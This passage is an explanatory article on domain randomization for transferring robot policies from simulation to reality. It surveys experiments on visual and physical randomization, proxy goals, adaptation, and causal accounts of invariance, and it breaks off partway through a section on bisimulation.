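# Domain randomization in robot learning and what it makes a policy invariant to

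## How robots are trained in randomized simulations

Domain randomization is a method of training robots in simulation. Engineers write a program that generates many virtual copies of a robot's surroundings, varying details such as the table's color, the lamp's position, the floor's slipperiness and the delay in a motor's response. They then train the robot's controller in all of them. None of the copies matches the real world exactly, and the method does not require an exact match. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote that with enough variety in training, reality "may appear to the model as just another variation". They tested the method on vision, and a network trained only on crude computer-drawn scenes located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Other groups have since applied it to walking robots, racing drones and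 a robot hand that turns a block in its fingers.

### Learning by reward, and why it happens in a simulator

A policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses, and sometimes what it remembers, to its next action. Reinforcement learning finds this rule by trial and error. The policy acts, a program gives each step a numerical score, called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The reward can be very simple. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The reward at each step was 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise, regardless of how the arm pushed it.

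Tobin and colleagues say that learning by trial and error usually takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on a physical robot, and that the random exploration can be dangerous. Collecting human demonstrations is also slow. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) cite one project that needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. A simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of such training, with a policy that then worked on the hardware.

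Simulators only approximate reality. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that most simulators let motors deliver torque instantly, treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and ignore the battery. Real motors lag, real limbs flex, and a drop in battery voltage weakens every joint. Learning makes these errors worse because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, which may include behavior that exploits flaws in the simulated physics. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators also often underestimate friction, so a policy may send the real motors commands too weak to move the robot at all.

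This mismatch is called the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the "performance gap", the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the robot, and stress that only the performance gap has to be small. Many people use "reality gap" for both. The usual test is zero-shot transfer, which means running the policy on the real robot with no further training.

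Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong parameter values, such as a simulated arm that weighs 3 kg when the real one weighs 3.4 kg. Another part is structural error, where the simulator cannot reproduce a real effect at any parameter setting. For example, if the simulator doesn't model slack in the gears, changing the mass or friction won't add it.

### One reward, many worlds

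Let μ stand for all the settings that define one simulated world, and ρ for the distribution from which the training program draws them. A policy π acting in world μ produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states s and actions a. Peng and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\,\Big]$$

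The inner average is the expected return in one world, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the outer average is taken over worlds. μ appears in p(τ | π, μ), which describes what happens when the robot acts, but not in the reward r. A puck on its target therefore scores 0 whether it is heavy or light.

In the puck task, the target moves from episode to episode, but the policy receives the target's position as an input and the scoring rule stays the same. Muratore and colleagues' general formula allows the reward to vary with the world's parameters, but they still describe domain randomization as the case where the environment changes and the robot's task stays qualitatively the same.

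A policy can have a high average return while failing badly in rare simulated worlds. Some variants therefore maximize the return over the worst fraction of sampled worlds. He and Xu judge that this caution is worthwhile when failure has serious consequences but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

The contents of μ depend on the task. For vision, Tobin and colleagues gave the objects, table, floor and robot random colors, gradients or checker patterns. They also changed the number and position of the lights, scattered up to ten irrelevant objects on the table, and moved the virtual camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box. For physics, Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm link, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the table's height. They added noise to the sensor readings and varied the time between actions as a simple model of delay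 in the real controller. Training for walking robots also includes random disturbances. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company's account of its own humanoid, lists trips, slips and shoves.

How often a parameter is redrawn also matters. Peng and colleagues drew masses and friction once per episode but let noise and delay change at every step. Muratore and colleagues use a stack of cubes to explain why some parameters are held fixed. If the cubes changed size at every step, they would lose contact or run into one another, and the stack would move in a way no real stack does. Unrealistic values are also more useful for some parameters than for others. Patterns that exist on no real object have made vision systems more robust, but no one has yet found a use for negative masses in training.

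### Measuring the robot, or practicing on it

The older way to address the reality gap is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for controlling a robot hand, uses a typical procedure. Engineers drive each joint back and forth with a wave-shaped command and record how it moves. They then replay the command in simulation and search for the stiffness and damping that bring the simulated motion closest to the real one. Randomization avoids most of this work, but *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) notes that a wide range leads to conservative behavior and that somebody still has to tune the ranges.

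Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured how much wide randomization can hurt performance on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulator in place of the real machine. The engineer's first guess put both mass and length at 1.0, when the hidden values were 2.0 and 1.5. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. Without any measurements, policies trained around the guess scored between −717 and −771, however wide the randomization. Ten measured runs and no randomization brought the score to −344. Randomizing over the entire plausible range gave −749, even though that range contained the true pendulum, because a single policy for every plausible pendulum was mediocre on the true one. The setting favors measurement, as Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge. Both simulators used the same equations and only two numbers were unknown, so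 there were no errors in the equations for a wide range to compensate for. They also suspect that the widest ranges needed longer training than they got.

Many teams combine system identification with randomization. *AdaDexTrack* identifies the joints of the arm and hand, then randomizes the dynamics anyway, with larger ranges for the objects in the hand's grip. The larger ranges seem sensible, since engineers can measure the robot but not every object it will pick up. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, went further with their legged robots and stopped randomizing the robot's own dynamics, while still varying the terrain, the ground friction and the pushes.

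Another remedy is fine-tuning, which continues training on data from the real robot. In an example from He and Xu, a grasping system succeeded in 70% of real attempts straight out of simulation and in 91% after 5,000 real grasps. Fine-tuning can correct errors that nobody thought to simulate, but it brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Mugs in a dishwasher

Suppose a household robot trains in a million random simulated kitchens to put dirty mugs into the dishwasher, and then has to do it in a real flat. Randomization might have achieved any of three things, which are easy to confuse because a successful demonstration shows all three at once.

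A robot trained in simulation to put mugs in a dishwasher may have to recognize one with a flowered pattern that no simulated mug had, in evening light that comes from the side. Its perception therefore has to work despite changes in pattern and lighting. The robot also has to lift the mug without knowing whether it is full or empty, wet or dry, so its movements have to work across a range of weights and friction. Finally, it has to pursue the intended goal of getting the mug into the dishwasher.

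Suppose the dishwasher is to the left of the sink in every one of the million kitchens. A policy that carries mugs to the left of the sink and a policy that carries them to the dishwasher both earn full reward, so the formula above gives the same value for each. In a flat with the dishwasher on the right, the first policy will find each mug, grip it securely and set it down in the wrong place. "Left of the sink" is a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Randomizing the dishwasher's position would help, whereas adding more random textures and friction would not.

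Even the first two of these abilities require different things of the network. The pattern on the mug is a nuisance variable, a feature that can change without changing what the robot should do. A policy should be invariant to nuisance variables, giving the same output whatever their values. The mug's weight does change what the robot should do, because a full mug needs a firmer grip than an empty one. A policy invariant to weight could only use one compromise grip for every mug. With a better policy, the robot would lift the mug a little, sense the load and tighten its grip. This is adaptation, which means inferring a hidden feature of the world from experience and changing behavior to suit it. Adaptation needs some form of memory, or an estimate computed from recent experience, because a single camera image does not show what a mug weighs. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory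 for this reason.

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared policies with and without adaptation on a real robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a goal. All the policies trained in the same randomized simulator, with boxes from 0.1 to 1 kg and a range of friction values. One policy received only the current state and the previous command. The others also received an estimate of the hidden physics, which a second network computed from recent movements. Over twelve combinations of box and surface, the policy without an estimate succeeded in 69% of real attempts, and the best policy with one succeeded in 78% on average. When the box's center of mass also varied, the figures fell to 32% and 48%. Adaptation thus helped more in the harder task, though more than half of the pushes still failed. The best results there came from a network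 trained to predict the box's next movement, while one trained to estimate the true mass and friction did little or no better (33%) than having no estimate.

### Noisy simulations in the 1990s

The idea is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s a group of researchers hoped to evolve robot controllers by keeping and mutating the fittest over many generations, which again required more trials than a real robot could survive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". Three years later Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with no noise, realistic noise and twice the realistic amount. They then judged by eye how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulated one, and scored it out of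 ten. The average scores for obstacle avoidance were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Too much noise did harm because controllers could evolve to rely on it. One light-seeking controller needed the random jolts to drive forward, and it jittered on the spot when run on the less noisy real robot.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that randomness should change from trial to trial so that a controller cannot rely on it. Features of the simulation with no basis in reality should vary so widely that a controller can succeed only by ignoring them. Features that model something real should vary slightly, so that the controller tolerates modeling errors. The way success was scored did not change. He conjectured that if this is done properly, it hardly matters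 how crude the simulation is, provided that a reliable controller evolves in it. Too much variation can prevent a reliable controller from evolving.

Jakobi's simulations were very crude. In one task, the robot passed a lamp in a corridor and had to turn toward the lamp's side at a T-junction. The program modeled the junction as two straight corridors, with arbitrary sensor readings where they should have met. The real robot behaved satisfactorily in all 60 trials. In another task, a camera-guided robot had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Jakobi had also swapped the two shapes between trials in simulation. If the triangle had always been on the left, a robot that simply went left would have scored as well as one that went to the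 triangle, as in the dishwasher problem.

Muratore and colleagues credit the 1995 experiments with arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. Recent methods differ mainly in altering the simulator's physical parameters directly. By 2026 randomization had become routine. Aljalbout and colleagues count it among the most popular ways of handling the reality gap. He and Xu, whose survey runs to November 2026, found it in work on legged robots, humanoids, robot hands and drones, often combined with a better-measured simulator or a policy that adapts as it runs. In industry, Figure reports training one network on thousands of simulated humanoids, each with its own physical parameters, and running it unchanged on ten real ones. People still mostly set the randomization ranges by trial and error, but language models can now propose them, and in one system that He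 and Xu review, the models' choices matched those of human designers.

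## Finding objects in real images after training on random textures

Of the three abilities in the mug example, perception that copes with new patterns and lighting is the easiest to test on its own, because a network can locate an object without moving anything. Tobin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone or a hexagonal prism. Each detector took one webcam picture of a table and output the x, y and z coordinates of its object. The training was supervised, with no reward or trial and error. The program that drew each simulated scene had also placed the object, so it could label every image with the correct coordinates. Training reduced the squared distance between the predicted and correct positions.

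The network was a slightly reduced version of VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, and took 224 × 224 pixel images. The object's color was random, so the detector could learn only its size and shape. The table's height stayed fixed, which removed an ambiguity, since an object on a higher table can look much like a closer one in a single picture from an uncalibrated camera.

Tobin and colleagues tested the detectors on 480 real webcam images, 60 for each shape. The object was alone in a third of the images, surrounded by other objects in another third, and partly hidden by one of those objects in the rest. They did not control the lighting or tidy away the cables on the floor. Average errors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 cm for objects standing alone and from 0.6 to 1.9 cm among other objects. Partly hidden objects were harder to locate, and the tetrahedron's average error rose to 3.2 cm.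 Errors on simulated images were only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the detectors were still less accurate on real ones.

The detectors were still accurate enough for grasping. Tobin and colleagues had a Fetch robot use two of their best detectors to find and pick up an object, testing each in 20 increasingly cluttered scenes. The robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. They also trained a detector for a can of Spam, using only geometric shapes as distractors, and then surrounded the real can with other groceries. The robot picked it up in 9 of 10 attempts. Ordinary motion-planning software used the estimated positions to plan the arm's movements, so these trials tested only perception.

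### Removing one kind of variation at a time

To find out which variations mattered, Tobin and colleagues left them out one by one and retrained on 20,000 images each time. The table gives the average error, in centimeters, on real images.

| Training | Object alone | Among distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
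| No camera variation | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A detector trained without distractors still did well on a bare table, but its error exceeded 7 cm when other objects were present. Varying the camera during training helped a little in every test condition, and adding noise made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

A separate experiment varied the number of texture and lighting combinations in the training images. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell sharply when there were fewer than 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 combinations, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so new combinations helped more than new object positions. The experiment cannot separate the effects of textures and lighting because it varied them together. OpenAI's later network for locating a Rubik's cube failed on real images when it was trained without any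 randomization.

Tobin and colleagues had expected to need a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. Pretraining helped when simulated images were scarce, and with it 5,000 simulated images were enough for fairly accurate results. With many more images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well, and for several shapes it did best. Simulated images with random textures could therefore replace real photographs entirely, at least for plain shapes on a table.

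### Why a checkered table can be better than a realistic one

The loss function helps to explain why textures that exist nowhere can prepare a network for real ones. Let x be the object's position, ξ everything random about the scene's appearance, and d(x, ξ) the detector's answer for the resulting image. For a fixed position, the average loss over appearances splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\lVert d(x,\xi)-x\rVert^2=\lVert \bar d(x)-x\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\lVert d(x,\xi)-\bar d(x)\rVert^2$$

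Here d̄(x) is the detector's average answer for position x, and the first term is the error of that average. The second term measures how much the answer varies when only the appearance changes, and it is zero exactly when the detector is invariant to appearance. Training on random textures therefore penalizes any dependence on color. The program also draws ξ independently of x, so color gives no information about position. A causal interpretation of visual randomization starts from this independence.

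With only a handful of textures, the network can make the second term small by learning a separate rule for each one, and its answer for a new table could then be anything. With thousands, it is easier for the network to rely on outlines, which are present whatever the surface looks like. The individual textures don't need to be realistic. A few realistic textures may even be harmful if they share a pattern, such as pale walls above a dark floor, that helps the network in the simulated building but misleads it in another.

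Sadeghi and Levine (2016) found evidence for this with a drone a few months before the tabletop experiments. In *CAD2RL*, they trained a policy to fly through simulated corridors with random furniture, lights and wall textures, using a pool of 200 textures of materials such as wood, carpet and stone. The policy received one camera image at a time, scored a grid of 41 × 41 flight directions by how well each would keep the drone clear of obstacles, and chose the best. In one real building, the drone flew 164 meters with 6 collisions. In a second, with narrower corridors and glossy walls, it flew 55 meters with 4. A version trained only to recognize whether the next meter was free collided 13 times in the first building and 7 times in the second, over almost the same distances. The policy also flew partway up a staircase, though its training included no stairs, and crashed into a glass door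 that reflected the corridor.

Real flights are too few and too variable for fine comparisons, so Sadeghi and Levine compared training sets on a simpler task, marking the free space in 620 real corridor images. A network trained on nine corridors with random textures and lights did better than one trained on the same corridors with fixed textures and lights. It also clearly beat a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings in the test images. The second comparison does not isolate the effect of varied surfaces, because the scan also had less variety in its layout.

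Results with cars were more mixed. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) covered simulated cars with random photographs and scattered geometric shapes around them. They trained three detectors on these scenes and separate copies of the detectors on Virtual KITTI, which imitates streets from the KITTI dataset. They then tested all of them on KITTI's real images, using average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. Two detectors scored higher after training on the random scenes (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1), but the best one scored higher after training on Virtual KITTI (79.7 against 78.1). The random set also had 100,000 images, while the Virtual KITTI set had only 2,500. Tremblay and colleagues argue that this is fair because random images take almost no effort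 to make, but the difference in size means that variety alone may not explain the two higher scores.

Realism helps in some respects. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of simple objects, using 30,000 images at each of eight levels of rendering quality. From the lowest level to the highest, the average error across the image fell from 4.4 to 0.5 cm. Most of the improvement came from adding directional lights, and much of the rest came from better shadows. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) found that random realistic materials worked better than random solid colors of the kind used in 2017 when training a humanoid to open doors. Success was only 5 to 20% without any visual randomization, but a tenth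 of their materials worked almost as well as the full set. A simulator can therefore combine realism with randomization by lighting its scenes accurately and choosing the surfaces at random.

### Testing for invariance directly

Showing invariance requires a test that changes one feature and checks that the output stays the same, so good accuracy on real images is not enough. Tobin and colleagues' distractor results come close to such a test. Their detectors also found objects next to others of the same color, which a detector that relied on color could not reliably do. Their images only suggest invariance to lighting, because they neither controlled the light nor deliberately varied it. The images do not test invariance to camera position, because the real camera never moved.

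Alghonaim and Johns got a different result on the same-color test. Their best networks could locate the target against unfamiliar backgrounds and among objects such as cups and candles, but not when a distractor shared its color. They had varied the target's color by only 10% around its real value, whereas Tobin and colleagues had drawn it from the whole range. The networks probably relied on color because it remained a useful clue in the narrower training set.

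Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, ran a larger set of such tests, all in simulation. They trained policies to move a robot arm to a red target, with and without random colors and textures on everything except the target, and then changed features that had been constant in training. For a simulated Fetch arm guided by the camera alone, a reflective table cut success to 45% without randomization, while the randomized policy still reached 97% of targets. In dim light the figures were 47% and 89%, and with the camera moved 20 cm they were 1% and 9%. Training on random textures had made the policy somewhat tolerant of reflections and dim light, which it had not seen in training, but hardly at all tolerant of a new viewpoint.

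Dai and colleagues also conclude that a policy can overfit to the random scenes themselves. A second robot arm, again without joint readings, learned to reach almost every target in the randomly colored scenes. In the simulator's plain default colors, which should have been an easy case, it reached only 65%. This result goes against the idea that reality will be just one more variation to the policy.

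Randomization can also leave a network treating each appearance separately. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to balance a simulated pole on a cart while the background color changed between episodes. The color had no bearing on the task, yet the policy's scores differed widely from one color to another, and the network represented the same situation differently depending on the color. They proposed to train on a single background and demand invariance explicitly, by minimizing

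$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The second, weighted by the constant λ, penalizes changes in the network's internal representation f when φ recolors the image s. The policy trained with this penalty scored consistently well across colors. In a car-racing game with backgrounds of every color, plain randomization failed to produce a working driver, but training with the penalty succeeded. Both tasks are small and simulated, but they show that varied training images do not guarantee invariance.

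### Moving the table matters more than repainting it

By 2026 the networks were far larger and controlled the robot directly. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. It is built on a model pretrained on images and text. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one containing a 7-billion-parameter language model to find out which randomized features help such policies in the real world. For each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell or stacking two bowls, they collected 100 simulated demonstrations per training condition and trained the model to imitate them.

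Three of the randomized factors concerned appearance: background textures from a library of 11,000, the color and position of the lights, and irrelevant objects on the table. The other two were the table's height, which varied by up to 3 cm in either direction, and the camera's position, which varied by up to 1 cm. The researchers tested each policy in simulated scenes with unfamiliar variations and then on a real robot, with new table coverings, lamps, distractors and objects. The study took more than 10,000 real trials. Success rates in the table are averaged over the five tasks.

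| Varied in training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Distractors | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| Table height, camera and background | 46% | 34% |
| All five factors | 53% | 38% |

Varying the table height by a few centimeters improved real performance more than using thousands of background textures, and randomizing appearance helped most when spatial factors were also randomized. Even with everything randomized, results ranged from 63% for stacking bowls to 12% for hitting a block with a hammer.

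Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the camera shows and how the arm moves, and their detailed results broadly support this. In the plainest real setup, with no new backgrounds or lamps, the bell-pressing policy succeeded once in 20 attempts after training without variation, 6 times after training with background variation, and 14 times after training with table-height variation. With different table coverings, the policy trained on different heights still did better than the one trained on different backgrounds (20 successes in 60 attempts against 8). None of the real tests deliberately changed the table's height or the camera's position, so the gain from height variation cannot come from coping with such changes. One plausible reason for the gain is that a real table and camera never stand exactly where their simulated counterparts do,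 and a small error in position is enough to miss a bell.

The policy has to respond to table height, as it does to the mug's weight, because a higher table changes where the hand must stop. It can estimate the height from the image, though, without touching anything first. Camera position is a nuisance variable in that it doesn't change the correct arm movement, but the network still has to interpret the shifted image correctly to produce that movement.

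Distractors seem far less important in Jin and colleagues' experiments than in Tobin and colleagues' 2017 study, but the two tests were different. Tobin and colleagues removed one factor from a method that already worked, while Jin and colleagues added one factor to a policy that mostly failed. Learning to ignore clutter helps little when the arm misses the bell even on an empty table. Clutter also remained the hardest of Jin and colleagues' real test conditions. The ranking of factors also depends on the ranges chosen, since there is no common scale for comparing 3 cm of table height with 11,000 textures.

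A much smaller real-robot test in *AffordSim* (2026) had similar results for the spatial factors. The strongest model put a banana on a plate in 5 of 10 trials with full randomization, but in only 1 of 10 when the objects' positions did not vary in training. Random lighting added only one success in ten trials.

Jin and colleagues also compared drawing a factor once per episode with redrawing it at every frame. Redrawing either the camera position or the background at every frame raised real-world success by about 6 percentage points on average. For placing a cup on a coaster, redrawing the background raised success from 10% to 23%. Redrawing the lighting added less than one point on average. They argue that the network can still learn to rely on a background that stays the same for a whole episode. They kept table height and distractors fixed within each episode, for much the same reason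 that the stacked cubes had to keep their size.

Reinforcement learning also improved transfer, even without randomization. Jin and colleagues continued training a slightly different version of the model by reinforcement learning in the unrandomized simulator. Its average real-world success rate rose from 6% to 33%, close to what imitation achieved with all five factors randomized. Reinforcement learning in randomized scenes reached 43%.

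### A humanoid trained in 150,000 scenes

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied visual randomization on a much larger scale. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to walk up to a bowl in an unfamiliar room and pick it up, guided by cameras on its head and wrist. They generated about 150,000 indoor scenes and varied the textures, lighting, tint of the robot's body, camera positions and lenses, and height of the surface under the bowl. A scripted controller with access to the exact position of everything performed the task once per scene, producing about 650 hours of demonstrations. The policy first learned to imitate these from camera images and joint readings, then improved through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise. A separate, pretrained controller handled balance and leg movement.

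More scenes helped only up to a point. Simulated success for the imitating policy rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and was still 67% with 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to the scripted controller, which switched from walking to reaching according to an internal counter that the policy could not observe. Reinforcement learning raised simulated success to 83%. On the real robot, in rooms it had never been in and with no further training, the imitating policy succeeded in 57% of 30 trials and the final policy in 73%.

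The real trials show that the whole system tolerates new rooms, but they provide less evidence about why. The policy processed images through DINOv3, a large vision network pretrained on real photographs and kept frozen. When the researchers replaced it with SigLIP, another pretrained network, and trained on the same randomized scenes, simulated success fell from 67% to 42% and real success fell from 57% to zero in ten trials. Heavy randomization was therefore not enough to make that version work on real images. Real success also fell to zero when they kept DINOv3 but had the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current ones, so appearance was not the only obstacle. They did not train a version without random textures, lights or cameras, so the 73% result only suggests that these variations contributed.

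## Randomization as causal intervention on a robot arm's images

A simulator that picks the table's color at random breaks any link between that color and the rest of the scene. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, use causal inference to explain why this helps a policy work on a real robot. They treat each random change as an intervention on one feature of the scene. If the reward stays the same whatever the table's color, color does not cause the reward, and a learner that sees enough such changes can learn to ignore it. They tested the idea on robot arms guided by camera images, and added a training penalty for representing equivalent scenes differently.

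The vocabulary comes from structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of sailors, for whom eating fruit supplies vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. Ordering every sailor to eat fruit is a hard intervention because it fixes the variable at one value. A soft intervention would change how likely sailors are to eat fruit. Merely observing which sailors choose fruit can mislead, since those sailors may be healthier for other reasons.

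For a robot arm, the hidden state s includes the positions of the arm and the target. A rendering function q turns s into an image, while the reward depends on s and the action. Randomizing the tabletop's appearance replaces q with another rendering function without changing the physics or the reward. Mozifian and colleagues also count changes to the finished image, such as crops and small shifts, as interventions. These changes, which engineers call data augmentation, require no access to the simulator.

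### A stable cause and a spurious cue

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it can classify nearly all of them by the color of the ground, but then fail on a cow at the beach. Grass is a spurious cue because it predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. Robots pick up such cues too. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. The horizontal demonstrations tended to have a white background. In front of white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a second book lay on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations responsible for this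 raised success to 84%.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand:

$$X_1\leftarrow\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y, such as a slightly inaccurate reading of its value. The task is to predict Y, and the training data come from two worlds, one where σ² is 10 and one where it is 20. The table gives the best linear rule in each world and its average squared error.

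| Inputs | Weights, σ² = 10 | Error | Weights, σ² = 20 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the rule based on X₁ alone has the same weight in both worlds, but rules that use the display, X₂, are far more accurate in those worlds. Pooling the data and minimizing the average error gives weights of about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. If someone then fixes the display at one million, the pooled rule is wrong by about 940,000, while the rule Ŷ = X₁ is as accurate as before. Training for the worst world doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the errors, and minimizing any such average here gives X₂ a large weight.

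Domain randomization changes the data instead. If a simulator sets the display, X₂, at random in every trial, regardless of Y, then X₂ carries no information about Y, and with enough data ordinary least squares gives it a weight of zero. This works only if someone knows to randomize X₂.

### Searching for what stays the same

When nobody can choose the interventions, a learner can still look for rules that hold in every world. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It starts from data collected in a set of worlds ℰ and a list of possible causes of Y. For every subset S of the list, it tests whether Y depends on the variables in S in the same way, and with the same spread of errors, in every world. It then keeps the variables that belong to all the subsets that pass:

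$$\hat S(\mathcal E)=\bigcap_{S\ \text{not rejected}}S$$

Suppose two worlds differ only in the spread of X₁, with the same noise in Y and in the display. The empty subset fails because the spread of Y changes, and X₂ alone fails because its best weight changes. X₁ alone passes, and so do X₁ and X₂ together, because the display works the same way in both worlds. X₁, the true cause, is the only variable in both passing subsets.

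If the test wrongly rejects a correct subset with probability at most α, the procedure includes a false cause with probability at most α. It may miss true causes, and it returns no causes when the data come from a single world. It would also reject X₁ in the table above, because the noise in Y changes between worlds. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and a camera image has thousands of pixels. The causes are also the objects in the image rather than individual pixels.

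Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization for such inputs. It learns a representation Φ of the raw data for which a single prediction rule w is the best one in every training world at once. In the example, Φ would keep X₁ and discard X₂. An exact search is difficult, so in practice they minimize

$$\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

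where Rᵉ is the error in world e. The penalty, weighted by λ, measures how much that error would change if all predictions were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. It is zero when no small rescaling would improve the predictions in any world. In larger versions of the example, with ten causes, ten effects and three training worlds, the weights it found were usually orders of magnitude more accurate than those from pooled training.

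The penalty is less reliable for flexible networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a nonlinear predictor can agree with the invariant one on almost all the training data, incur almost no penalty, and still behave like an ordinary predictor in a sufficiently different environment. According to *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), spurious features become more able to fit a training set perfectly by themselves as their number grows, so a penalty based on training error may fail to exclude them.

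### Two theorems about which changes help

Mozifian and colleagues derive their first theorem from invariant causal prediction. They assume that the variables X₁, …, Xₙ make up the robot's state and that the reward R has a linear relationship with them, with Gaussian noise. If the training worlds include an intervention on every variable, the learner can identify the direct causes of the reward:

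$$\big(\forall i\;\exists e\in\mathcal E:\ e\text{ intervenes on }X_i\big)\;\Rightarrow\;S(\mathcal E)=\mathrm{PA}(R)$$

PA(R) is the set of parents of R in the causal graph, and S(ℰ) is the set of variables the procedure would keep given unlimited data. According to Mozifian and colleagues, this explains why random textures don't have to be realistic, as long as texture varies.

The result they build on, by Peters and colleagues, has stricter conditions. For each variable, there must be at least one world in which only that variable changes. If a variable is held constant, its value must differ from its usual average. Peters and colleagues also prove a version in which the noise in all the variables changes at once between two sets of data. That version is closer to domain randomization, which redraws many features together.

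The second theorem depends on bisimulation, a precise definition of what it means for two situations to be the same for a task. States s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of equivalent states,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a)$$

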